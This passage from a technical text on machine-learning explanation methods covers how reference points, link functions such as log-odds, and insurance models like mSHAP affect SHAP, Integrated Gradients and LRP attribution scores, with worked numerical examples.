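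Higgs and colleagues compared reference points using a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of the atmosphere whose states trace out the two wings of a butterfly. With the mean state as the reference point, Integrated Gradients treated the two wings roughly alike. With a deliberately odd choice, an extreme state at the edge of the left wing, the scores were close to zero for states nearby and grew towards the right wing. A variable can thus look important only because its value is far from the reference point. They also tried SHAP with real states close to the one being explained as the background, and the pattern of scores became more like that of the gradient.

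A user who picks a real case as the reference avoids most of these problems. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, study banks' forecasts of loan losses, where the natural comparison is the previous forecast. Its inputs and output are both on file, so the user already has the reference point and the reference value that goes with it. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) recommends the previous month or year for business figures for the same reason. It recommends a distribution of cases if any single case would be noisy or arbitrary.

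Bank analysts usually switch from the old inputs to the new ones in one arbitrary order, so Mei and Lin consider the Shapley value instead. With five groups of inputs, computing it takes 30 more runs of the forecasting system on mixtures of old and new inputs. Even though the reference is a real set of inputs, some mixtures may not run at all, for instance if the new model can't read the old data file. Inputs that depend on each other in this way have to switch together and share one score.

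Inputs between the reference point and the input being explained matter more when the two are far apart. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in an artificial model's output around a circle, always far from the input being explained. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the reference point to the input. Their alternative method starts from the spread of values in the data and gradually narrows it around the input. On three regression tasks with tabular data, its scores were much steadier than those of Integrated Gradients under small changes to the input, although KernelSHAP better predicted the direction in which features move the output. The alternative took about 1.5 seconds per explanation on one task, compared with a few milliseconds, and its scores add up to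 a change in an average output, not exactly to the prediction minus a reference value.

Letzgus and colleagues advise asking the user for the reference value, since the right one depends on what the user wants to know. Higgs and colleagues recommend reporting the reference value with every attribution. But Mamalakis and colleagues argue that a single uninformative reference point should suffice for classification, because the classes already define the comparison.

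### Clipping, retraining and restructuring

Users often know the reference value, such as last year's price, but have no particular input in mind. Letzgus and colleagues describe three ways to build that value into the explanation by changing the function or the network instead of searching for a new reference point. All three start from *g(x)* = *f(x)* − *ỹ*, the prediction minus the reference value *ỹ*.

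**Clipping** replaces *g* with max(0, *g*), as in the auction with a base price. The old reference point, where *f* was zero, still gives zero, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still use it. Clipping works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. It can't explain why the item sold for 1,100 dollars rather than 1,500, because the clipped function is zero at both the reference point and the item.

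Clipping can also introduce a bias. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less significant. For example, a model might add 900 dollars for one feature and 200 for another. Neither amount exceeds 1,000 dollars alone, but together they exceed it by 100. Clipping creates an interaction between the features that the original model doesn't have, so the clipped Shapley values are 50 dollars each, even though one feature contributes more than four times as much as the other.

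LRP needs a different fix because it doesn't take a reference point as an input. According to Higgs and colleagues, each version of its rule implies a separate reference for every neuron, so there is no single input to replace. Subtracting *ỹ* from the bias of the last neuron turns the network's output into *g*, but the features' scores stay the same and the subtracted amount goes to the bias as an unexplained remainder, so the layers below have to change as well.

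**Retraining** fits a copy of the network to the shifted targets. The developer chooses a band of outputs around the reference value and minimises the copy's squared error on cases inside that band. The last bias has to stay at its original value, or training may change only that bias. The targets are still in dollars, so the scores are too. The main risk is that the copy computes the same predictions differently, in which case the scores explain the copy rather than the original network. Each new reference value also requires another round of training.

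**Restructuring** rewrites the last layers without any training, and the new network computes *f(x)* − *ỹ* exactly. It requires a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear output, which many networks have. The auction model can be written in this form, with bids *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and a superscript plus for "zero if negative":

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^+ +\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^+ +\tfrac12(x_2-x_1)^+$$

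For bids of 1,100 and 900, the three neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0. Half the sum of these activations is 1,100, the selling price. The 2,000 represents the general level of the bids, and the 200 represents the difference between them.

The next step is to find activations that would have produced the reference value. Many combinations would do. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by a rule they call flooding, which lowers every activation by the same amount *t*, but never below zero:

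$$\tilde a_j=(a_j-t)^+,\qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \tilde a_j w_j=\tilde y$$

With *t* = 100, the activations become 1,900, 100 and 0, and half their sum is 1,000. Subtracting them from the original activations leaves 100, 100 and 0, and half their sum is the 100 dollars to be explained. The general level of the bids accounted for ten elevenths of the output before flooding. It now accounts for half of the 100 dollars, and the difference between the bids accounts for the other half.

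Each neuron now has a constant *ã* subtracted from its activation, which standard LRP rules can't handle. The last step replaces it with three ordinary ReLU neurons, where *z* is the neuron's total input:

$$(z)^+-\tilde a=(z-\tilde a)^+ +(-z)^+ -(-z+\tilde a)^+$$

If *z* is larger than *ã*, only the first term on the right is active, and it equals *z* − *ã*. If *z* lies between 0 and *ã*, only the last term is active, and it also equals *z* − *ã*. If *z* is negative, the last two terms add up to −*ã*. The layer is three times as large as before, but the output is exactly *f(x)* − *ỹ* for every input.

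The effect on the bidders depends on the LRP rule. In their benchmark, Letzgus and colleagues use a version that gives positive weights 3.5 times their normal influence in the first layer. On the original auction network, this rule assigns about 680 dollars to the first bidder and 420 to the second, close to the Shapley values. Rescaled to total 100, these scores are 62 and 38. On the restructured network, with no share assigned to the biases, it gives 93 and 7, compared with 100 and 0 for the clipped Shapley values.

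### The 2022 benchmark

Letzgus and colleagues tested these remedies on five small datasets with 4 to 13 features each. Three are artificial: an auction with eight bidders, a linear function, and Friedman's nonlinear function. The other two cover diabetes progression in 442 patients and house prices in 506 districts of Boston. For each dataset, they trained a network with 256 hidden neurons and measured the squared error of its LRP scores against clipped Shapley values. They then divided this by the squared error of random scores that add up to the right total, so a result of 1 is no better than guessing.

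With the reference value halfway between the network's output for a zero input and its highest output, the errors were as follows.

| Dataset | Rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all datasets and reference values, the error from restructuring was more than 22% lower than the error from rescaling, and the error from retraining was 17% lower. Another simple method subtracts an equal share of the reference value from every feature's score, and it was usually far worse than guessing. Restructuring is also nearly as quick as ordinary LRP, so it is the better default for networks that allow it.

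Restructuring still had an error of 0.61 for the highest reference value on the Boston data, more than half that of random scores. Flooding also works less well when a network's coarse effects are spread over many neurons with small activations, because the rule can't separate them from fine effects. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that this is why restructuring had a larger advantage in networks with only 20 hidden neurons.

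The benchmark has problems too. Clipping creates interactions even in a linear model, so the "correct" scores for the linear dataset include interactions that the model doesn't have. Clipping also requires a prediction above the reference value, so the benchmark leaves out every case in which the user wants to know why a prediction is so low.

### The same face at 10, 40 and 80 years

Such cases come up in an experiment by Letzgus and colleagues, who trained a network on about 20,000 photographs of faces to predict age in years. They restructured the network for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years and explained its predictions for people aged 1, 50 and 96.

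With a reference value of 10 years, nearly the whole face of the 96-year-old counts towards a higher age. This is true but not very informative, since almost everything about an old face differs from a child's. With a reference value of 80 years, the scores concentrate around the eyes. The 50-year-old's face has no strongly positive or negative areas when the reference value is 40 years, which Letzgus and colleagues take to mean that nothing in the face is unusual for that age group. For the baby, the region around the eyes matters most when the reference value is 10 years. With higher reference values, the baby's hat becomes more important, possibly because the network responds to it as it would to white hair.

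The baby's predicted age is below all three reference values, and the usual method of lowering activations would not reach them. For such cases, Letzgus and colleagues therefore changed the flooding rule to raise the activations of neurons that increase the predicted age and lower the others. They chose this version by hand and the benchmark didn't cover it, so the explanations of why someone looks young have less support than those of why someone looks old. In the lower layers, they also used an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues advise against that rule when the sign of the output matters, because it discards opposing evidence.

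### Cutting the prediction into bands

Retraining and restructuring both produce a network for one reference value. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, prepare explanations for many reference values at once. They cut the output range into bands of equal width *τ* and define one function for each band, which measures how much of the prediction falls inside it:

$$z_m=\min\bigl(\max(f(x)-m\tau,\,0),\,\tau\bigr),\qquad m=0,1,2,\dots$$

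If an output is never negative, the amounts in the bands add up to the prediction. With bands 500 dollars wide, the auction price of 1,100 dollars fills two bands and puts 100 dollars in a third. An attribution method can then explain each band separately. The Shapley values below use an auction with no bids as the reference point.

| Band | Part of the price | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
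| 0 to 500 dollars | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 500 to 1,000 dollars | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 dollars | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,100 | 650 | 450 |

The bottom row shows the explanation against a reference value of 0, and the row above shows it against the base price. Either bidder could have filled the lowest band alone, so they share it equally. The second bidder's share shrinks as the price rises.

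A query is a weighted sum of bands. To find out why the price is above 500 dollars, the user gives the lowest band a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. The first bidder then gets a score of 400 dollars and the second gets 200. For linear methods, such as the Shapley value, software can calculate the scores for each band once and combine them for any later query. The user can also choose weights between 0 and 1, for example to bring the bands in gradually around a reference value. The scores are then still in dollars, but their total is no longer the difference between the prediction and a single reference value.

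Shapley values and Integrated Gradients still need a reference point, and XpertAI uses the same one for every band. If the model's output at that point is low, the attributions in each band above the prediction sum to zero, so they can't show why a price isn't higher.

LRP again needs changes inside the network, since all the bands depend on one output neuron. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon train a separate top section for each band. Its output has to match the original prediction within the band, but outside the band it only has to be on the correct side. They also switch off neurons at random during training, so that the new sections respond to missing information as the original network does and are less likely to rely on different features.

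The test replaced features one after another with values from cases whose output was near the reference value, starting with the features with the highest or the lowest scores. The more the resulting change in output departs from a straight line, the better the scores identify the features that matter for that comparison. The table shows the improvement over the ordinary use of each method, with three bands and cases from the highest band.

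| Dataset | Gain with LRP | Gain with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, placed on a numerical scale | 50.7% | 7.2% |
| Wine quality | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Friedman | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| California house prices | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Diabetes | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Every dataset shows a gain, though the size varies widely. Integrated Gradients had less room for improvement on the digits, wine and Friedman data, probably because it already started from the average input, which ordinary LRP can't do. The test uses only the order of the scores, so these gains don't show that the amounts are more accurate. The 2022 benchmark and XpertAI's test on a wind turbine with known power losses do compare amounts.

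The wine model predicts the average rating of about 1,700 Spanish red wines from features such as price, year, body, acidity and region. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon looked at the wines it rated in the top 1.5%, which they call excellent. With ordinary Integrated Gradients, price is by far the most important feature. The bands show that price is the main thing that sets an excellent wine apart from a poor one, but that it matters much less in comparison with an average wine and hardly at all in comparison with a good one, where the other features together count for far more. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that a buyer who wants a decent wine shouldn't go for the cheapest, and one who wants an excellent wine should ask a wine seller. The explanations describe how a model that accounts for about 70% of the variation in ratings uses price, so they don't show that a higher price makes a wine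 better.

In a model that predicts age from faces, ordinary LRP gives positive scores to most of the face, including the mouth, when the predicted age is above 77. An explanation of only the band above 77 years gives the area around the mouth negative scores, while the eyes stay positive. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon checked this by pasting in eyes or mouths from the average face in the dataset, which is younger. Younger eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but a younger mouth raised it for many of the people. At the top of the age range, the band's explanation therefore had the correct sign for the mouth's effect, which the explanation of the whole prediction did not show.

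## What if the model works on another scale, such as log price or log-odds?

Many models add up the features' contributions on one scale and report the prediction on another. Statisticians call the transformation between the two scales a link function. A model of house prices may use a log link, in which the contributions add up to the logarithm of the price and the software then applies the exponential function to get dollars. A model of loan defaults may add up contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*.

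Standardising the prices before training is harmless, because multiplying each score by the standard deviation converts it back to dollars. If the model predicts log price, however, the size of a score in dollars depends on the effects of the other features on the price. Adding 1 to the log price multiplies the price by about 2.72, which adds 172,000 dollars to the price of a 100,000-dollar house and 1,718,000 dollars to that of a 1,000,000-dollar house.

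### A price made of factors

Suppose a model starts from a base price of 100,000 dollars, multiplies it by 4 for a sought-after location, and multiplies it by 0.5 because the house is in poor condition. The predicted price is 200,000 dollars. On the log scale, location contributes +1.386 and condition contributes −0.693. These add up to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because the predicted price is twice the base price.

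In dollars, the amount to explain is 100,000, and the contributions depend on the order of the two steps.

| Order | Location | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | +300,000 | −200,000 |
| Condition first | +150,000 | −50,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +225,000 | −125,000 |

Someone who has only the log scores might instead divide the 100,000 dollars in proportion to them. Each log unit is then worth about 144,000 dollars, so location gets +200,000 and condition gets −100,000. Both splits are in dollars and add up to the right total.

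Integrated Gradients gives the proportional split if the model's inputs are the two logarithms, with zero as the reference for both, because the output then depends only on their sum. If the inputs are the factors 4 and 0.5, with 1 as the reference for both, it gives +225,000 and −125,000 dollars, like the Shapley value. Each score can therefore change by 25,000 dollars depending on whether a developer stores the factors or their logarithms.

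### Two kinds of average

The scale also affects the base value, the average output that many explanations start from. Two houses priced at 100,000 and 400,000 dollars have an average price of 250,000 dollars. Averaging their log prices and converting back to dollars gives 200,000, the geometric mean (the square root of 100,000 × 400,000). A house with a predicted price of 225,000 dollars is therefore above the base value on the log scale but below it in dollars.

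Training on log prices can change the prediction itself in the same way. If two houses with identical features sold for $100,000 and $400,000, a model that minimises the squared error of log prices will predict $200,000 for a third such house. A standard regression with a log link, fitted to the prices themselves, will predict $250,000.

Suppose both reference houses are in good condition, and the one at 400,000 dollars has the same sought-after location as the house in the example, while the one at 100,000 dollars doesn't.

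| Scores | Location | Condition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log price | +0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Factors | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Shapley values of the price | +112,500 dollars | −162,500 dollars | −50,000 dollars |
| Logs converted against each reference house | +100,000 dollars | −150,000 dollars | −50,000 dollars |

The house is exactly average on the log scale but $50,000 below average in dollars. No multiplier can turn log scores that add up to zero into dollar scores that add up to −$50,000, so a user can't convert the scores to dollars after the averaging.

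The last row avoids this by converting first and averaging afterwards. It follows a rule from Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, who wanted to explain chains of models in which one model's output is another's input. A link function can serve as the last step of such a chain. Their generalised rescale rule then becomes

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\phi_i^{\log}(x,b)\;\frac{f(x)-f(b)}{\log f(x)-\log f(b)}$$

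Here *D* is the set of reference cases, *f* is the price, and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>log</sup>(*x*, *b*) is feature *i*'s log score when *x* is compared with case *b*. The fraction is the dollars per log unit for that comparison. The rule adds almost no computing time, and Chen and colleagues also use it to explain a classifier's probability or loss.

The rule works poorly when the log scores cancel. If one factor doubles the price and another halves it, the denominator is zero. The rule then sets the fraction to zero, so both features get a score of zero. For a base price of 100,000 dollars, the Shapley values of the price are +75,000 and −75,000 dollars. If the second factor were 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the rule would give about +69,000 and −69,000 dollars.

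The cleanest solution is to explain the price itself from the start, with a method such as KernelSHAP that needs only the model's final output. This takes longer to compute than TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for models made of many decision trees. TreeSHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the results, which works for the log price if it is the sum of the trees' outputs. It doesn't work for the price in dollars, because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of the exponentials.

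### Factors, as actuaries use them

Insurers often don't need scores in the unit of the prediction. Actuaries, who set insurance premiums, traditionally multiply a base rate by a factor for each characteristic of the customer, so a score expressed as a factor, such as 1.2, suits them well. *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications*, a set of lecture notes, gives the SHAP values for one policy in a French car insurance dataset. The model predicts the frequency of claims and was built with LightGBM, tree software that returns the scores on the log scale. Applying the exponential function turns them into factors.

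| Feature | SHAP value (log scale) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| New car | +0.862 | 2.37 |
| Driver aged 18 | +0.650 | 1.92 |
| Regular petrol | +0.333 | 1.39 |
| Car brand | +0.168 | 1.18 |
| Engine power | −0.133 | 0.88 |
| Region | −0.037 | 0.96 |
| Population density | −0.036 | 0.96 |
| All features | +1.806 | 6.09 |

The base value of −2.371 corresponds to 0.093 claims per year, and multiplying by 6.09 gives the predicted 0.57. A factor has no unit, so it doesn't give the number of claims a feature adds. The driver's age adds about 0.09 claims per year if its factor multiplies the base value alone, and about 0.20 if it is applied after the factor for the new car.

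*Multiplicative SHAP Values* (Wu, 2025) argues for presenting explanations as multiplicative factors in insurance pricing. It adapts X-SHAP, an earlier method that calculates Shapley values for the logarithm of the prediction and then exponentiates them. A factor of 1.25 is a 25% loading, a factor of 0.90 is a 10% discount, and the premium is the base value multiplied by all the factors. The method requires a model whose predictions are always positive.

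Wu's worked example is less convincing than the formula. It explains an invented premium of 726 dollars as the portfolio average of 600 multiplied by five factors (1.128, 1.049, 0.919, 1.100 and 1.012). The product is right, but the factors are not Shapley values of single features, because the first is a "baseline adjustment" that belongs to no feature and the last two belong to combinations of features. The security system gets a discount of 8.1%, although in the table of inputs it raises the premium from 600 to 630 dollars. Wu also suggests that the method keeps the ratio between young and old drivers the same for every type of vehicle, which would require that the driver's age and the type of vehicle don't interact in the model. In the French data, one brand of car raises the predicted frequency of claims only if the car is new, so the factor for that brand has to vary with the car's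 age.

Factors are convenient for combining models when their predictions are multiplied, but not when they are added. If an insurer predicts fire and storm costs separately and adds them, factors of 1.3 for fire and 1.1 for storms can't be combined into a factor for the total premium without knowing the size of each cost, whereas dollar amounts can simply be added.

### mSHAP: dollars from two models that multiply

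Insurers often price car insurance by predicting the number of claims per year (the frequency) with one model and the average cost of a claim (the severity) with another. Multiplying the two predictions gives the expected cost in dollars per year. If both models have a log link, the lecture notes recommend adding their SHAP values on the log scale, which gives a factor for each feature. In *mSHAP*, Matthews and Hartman (2021) instead wanted to calculate scores in dollars from the SHAP values that TreeSHAP quickly produces for each model.

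Let *f* be the predicted frequency for one policy and *g* the predicted severity. SHAP splits each into an average and one score per feature, with *s<sub>j</sub>* in claims per year and *t<sub>j</sub>* in dollars per claim:

$$f=\mu_f+\sum_j s_j,\qquad g=\mu_g+\sum_j t_j$$

Multiplying these out gives

$$fg=\mu_f\mu_g+\sum_j\bigl(\mu_f t_j+\mu_g s_j\bigr)+\sum_j\sum_k s_j t_k$$

Every term is in dollars per year. Terms with a single feature go to that feature, and mSHAP splits each term with two different features equally between them. Feature *j* therefore gets the initial score

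$$m_j=\mu_f t_j+\mu_g s_j+\tfrac12\sum_k\bigl(s_j t_k+s_k t_j\bigr)$$

These scores add up to *fg* − *μ<sub>f</sub>μ<sub>g</sub>*. But the natural reference value is the average predicted cost, *μ<sub>h</sub>*, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. The difference is a leftover amount that mSHAP has to distribute among the features:

$$\alpha=\mu_f\mu_g-\mu_h$$

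This is minus the covariance between the two models' predictions. If policies with frequent claims also tend to have expensive ones, the average cost is higher than *μ<sub>f</sub>μ<sub>g</sub>*, and α is negative.

For example, suppose the average policy has 0.10 claims per year and the average claim costs 3,000 dollars. For a young driver with a cheap car, the model predicts a frequency of 0.15, with age contributing +0.06 and the car −0.01. It predicts a severity of 2,500 dollars, with age contributing +200 and the car −700. The expected cost is 375 dollars. The initial scores are +190 dollars for age and −115 for the car, and they add up to 375 − 300 = 75. If the average predicted cost over all policies is 320 dollars, α is −20, and the final scores have to add up to 375 − 320 = 55.

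Matthews and Hartman tried four ways to share out α: equally, in proportion to the initial scores, in proportion to their absolute values, and in proportion to their squares.

| Rule for sharing out −20 dollars | Age | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +180.0 | −125.0 |
| Initial scores | +139.3 | −84.3 |
| Absolute values | +177.5 | −122.5 |
| Squares | +175.4 | −120.4 |

Sharing in proportion to the initial scores changes them far more than the other rules do, because positive and negative scores partly cancel in the denominator. To distribute 20 dollars, it subtracts about 51 from the score for age and adds about 31 to the score for the car. The changes grow as the sum of the initial scores approaches zero.

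None of the rules is exact in general. If both models are additive and the features are independent, a feature's exact Shapley value is its initial score minus the covariance between its effects on frequency and severity. If the whole covariance of 20 in the example came from age, because young drivers have more claims and costlier ones, age would get +170 dollars and the car would stay at −115. The correct share of α then depends on the feature's effects across all policies, not on the size of its score for this one.

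To choose a rule, Matthews and Hartman trained pairs of tree models on artificial data with three features and compared mSHAP with KernelSHAP's scores for the product. They rated agreement in sign, value and rank on a combined scale from 0 to 3 and averaged the results over 2,520 runs.

| Rule | Score out of 3 | Same sign | Same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 2.27 | 84.8% | 62.5% |
| Squares | 2.21 | 81.8% | 60.8% |
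| Equal shares | 2.20 | 83.7% | 59.4% |
| Initial scores | 1.99 | 71.4% | 56.2% |

Matthews and Hartman therefore chose absolute values, which were also narrowly the best in further runs with 10 to 50 features. The test is less broad than it looks from the number of runs, because they use only 12 pairs of equations and otherwise vary only the tolerances of the scoring measure. Some of the equations also produce negative values, which claims and costs can't have, so the agreement on real insurance data could be better or worse. KernelSHAP is also an estimate, so not every disagreement with it is an error in mSHAP.

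For a model with 45 features, KernelSHAP took about 2.27 seconds per policy on a laptop, or 131 days for a test set of five million policies. mSHAP took 0.00175 seconds per policy, or less than three hours in total. That makes mSHAP a sensible way to look for patterns across a whole portfolio. But about 15% of its scores had a different sign from KernelSHAP's, so an insurer that has to justify one customer's premium to a regulator would do better to use KernelSHAP.

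### What the software explains by default

The software often chooses the scale for the user. In DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform, the scale depends on the explainer, according to the platform's *SHAP reference*. TreeExplainer, which handles tree models, gives scores on the scale before the link. PermutationExplainer, which works on any model, gives them in the unit of the prediction. The platform picks the explainer to suit the model, and regression models with skewed targets, such as prices, may use a log link. For two models of the same house prices, the same feature can therefore have a score of 0.2 log units in one and 40,000 dollars in the other.

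Adding the base value and the scores shows which scale the scores are on. If the sum equals the prediction, the scores are in the prediction's unit. If the sum equals the prediction only after the exponential function is applied, the scores are in log units. If the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, is needed instead, the scores are in log-odds.

The sum can also fail to match the prediction for other reasons. DataRobot calculates SHAP values as if every policy had an exposure of 1, so for a policy that covers half a year, the user has to halve the result. Developers can also add a fixed offset before the link, and this offset gets no score. They can also cap the predictions, for instance to prevent negative ones. DataRobot's interface shows the base value in the unit of the prediction, so a user who takes it from there has to apply the link before adding scores in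 log units.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Classifiers raise the same problem more often, since many of them add up log-odds and report a probability. The logistic function converts a log-odds value *z* into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a score of +2 has very different effects on the probability.

| Log-odds | Probability | Change |
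|---|---|---|
| From −6 to −4 | From 0.2% to 1.8% | +1.6 percentage points |
| From −2 to 0 | From 11.9% to 50% | +38.1 percentage points |
| From 2 to 4 | From 88.1% to 98.2% | +10.1 percentage points |

The choice of scale can also change which features appear to matter. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives Shapley values for three outputs of one simple credit model: the log-odds, the probability, and the decision to accept or reject. The model's two features are assumed to be independent and normally distributed. Suppose the model predicts repayment, the average log-odds are 1, and the features' contributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1. For an applicant exactly average in both features, the formulas give approximately these values.

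| Output | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 64% | +7 points | +2 points | 73% |
| Decision to accept (above 50%) | 67% | +24 points | +9 points | 100% |

Being average contributes nothing on the log-odds scale, but it counts in the applicant's favour on the probability and decision scales. Most applicants are on the part of the curve where a fall in log-odds lowers the probability more than an equal rise raises it, so the average probability is lower than the probability of the average applicant. Finding out that someone is average rules out the bad extremes. The scores for the decision also jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can have very different explanations. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no single Shapley explanation, and that the right one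 depends on how the lender uses the output.

A lender who wants to know the expected loss should use probabilities, because each percentage point of default risk is worth the same number of dollars on a given loan. On a loan of 50,000 dollars with nothing to recover after a default, a rise in risk from 10% to 20% raises the expected loss by 5,000 dollars. The same change in log-odds, starting from a risk of 1%, raises it by only about 600 dollars. Chen and colleagues add that probabilities are often easier for non-technical collaborators to understand.

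The main argument for log-odds is that contributions from different pieces of evidence add together on that scale. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, give the clearest case, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. Each feature then adds the logarithm of how many times more common its value is in one class than in the other. For two classes, they show that a feature's Shapley value is this amount minus its average over the reference population. The values of the other features don't affect it, but they would affect a score in percentage points.

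Credit analysts call such a log ratio the weight of evidence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) defines a version for models whose features overlap or interact. It measures how much a feature changes the log-odds of default once the rest of the credit record is known. If the record without the applicant's use of revolving credit implies a default risk of 10%, and the full record implies 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The logarithm of that factor, 0.81, is the conditional weight of evidence.

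These conditional weights don't always sum to the total, even though they are in log-odds. If a record lists the same missed payment twice, removing either entry loses no information, so each has a weight of zero even though the missed payment is informative. If two features are informative only in combination, each may get the full weight, and the sum is then twice the total. Sudjianto and Burakov correct the sum by averaging the weights over all orders of adding the features, which gives Shapley values again.

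Even so, the SHAP values that software reports in log-odds are generally not weights of evidence. When a feature is unknown, the software averages the model's log-odds over the feature's possible values, whereas a weight of evidence requires averaging the probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The average probability is only 74%, or 1.05 in log-odds. The software may also ignore how unknown features depend on known ones, and the model's probabilities may be wrong. A lender can still use these scores to explain how the model reached its output, but shouldn't present them as the strength of the evidence that someone will default.

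Log-odds also keep responding when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In one illustration, a medical note contains two signs of an emergency, either of which would be enough. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%, so an explanation in percentage points makes the sign look minor. Delaunay's S1-SHAP applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds. It calculates them from the returned probabilities, so it needs no extra runs of the model and no access to the model's internals.

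To test it, Delaunay gave the models rules with a known answer, such as treating a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. The interaction between two words is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. The table shows how often these interactions revealed the correct rule. Each row covers 26 to 28 cases.

| Rule | Explaining probabilities | Explaining log-odds |
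|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both words are necessary | 100% | 92.0% |

Log-odds help when several words could each produce the result alone, because the probability is already close to 100%. They do slightly worse when two words are both necessary, because they magnify small changes near zero. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is about as large in log-odds as a fall from 91% to 50%, though few users would care about the first. S1-SHAP therefore keeps probabilities between 0.01% and 99.99%.

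However, the advantage was limited to interactions. With ordinary scores, one per word, KernelSHAP on probabilities also ranked all the code words at the top in every either-or case. On natural texts, S1-SHAP was better at finding words whose removal lowers the log-odds, but Delaunay found no statistically significant difference between the two methods when measuring the fall in probability. So the choice of scale may make little difference to a list of the words that mattered most, but it matters more if the reader will use the amount attributed to each word.

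A language model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a raw score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an amount attributed to one logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it suits questions such as why the model wrote "Paris" and not "London". Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so they are convenient for explaining a whole sentence, but they flatten out near 100%. A fall from 98.9% to 94.3% is 1.7 in log-odds and only 0.05 in log-probability. Delaunay reports that work on explaining language models by removing words has almost always used plain probabilities, which flatten out near both 0% and 100%. With more than two options, S1-SHAP uses the log-odds of the chosen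 option against all the others together. Some models also return a "confidence" that is none of these. In one of Delaunay's examples, the chosen option has a probability of 89.6% and a confidence of 0.632. The confidence measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so an attribution of it would not be in percentage points of probability.

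## Can scores be compared and added up across data points?

In the first house model, a 20-year-old house gets +10,000 dollars for its age if the reference house is 30 years old, and a 50-year-old house gets the same score if its reference house is 60 years old. Although both scores come from the same model and are in dollars, they don't mean that age affects both prices equally, because the reference houses differ. Against the 30-year-old reference house, the 50-year-old house gets −20,000 dollars.

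Scores for two cases can be compared if they divide up the same output of the same model, in the same unit and against the same reference. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) arranges the scores in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. If SHAP uses one set of background cases and one link function throughout, the scores in each row add up to that case's prediction minus a reference value that is the same for every row. A user can then read down a column, for example to find the houses where floor area adds the most to the predicted price.

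The same feature value can get different scores at different data points. In the model that multiplies area by a local rate, 20 additional square metres get a score of 60,000 dollars in a district with the reference rate of 3,000 dollars per square metre, and 70,000 dollars where the rate is 4,000. This difference comes from the model, in which space is worth more in the second district.

### Heatmaps scaled one by one

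Software for image heatmaps often divides each image's scores by the largest score in that image, so the strongest pixel always gets the darkest colour. Suppose a network's age estimate is 2 years above the reference value for one face and 40 years above it for another. If the two sets of scores are proportional, the heatmaps look identical. The same scaling gives scores of 1 and −0.2 both for a house with scores of 60,000 and −12,000 dollars and for a house with scores of 600 and −120 dollars.

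A single colour scale for all images, with a legend in years, lets readers compare scores across images, but images with small scores look pale. Some displays also stretch the scale to bring out weak scores. In one of their pictures of molecules, Letzgus and colleagues raise the scores to the power of 0.7 to make the bonds easier to see. A score ten times as large as another then looks only about five times as large. A reader can still use the colours to find a bond, but can't add up energies from them.

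### Clustering cases by their scores

Clustering groups similar cases, so it needs a measure of how far apart two cases are. With raw features, someone has to decide how many square metres count as much as one kilometre. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) calls this one of the most challenging problems in clustering and proposes clustering the attributions instead. In the first house model, if two houses differ by 10 square metres and 2 kilometres, their attributions differ by 30,000 and 8,000 dollars, whatever units the features are measured in.

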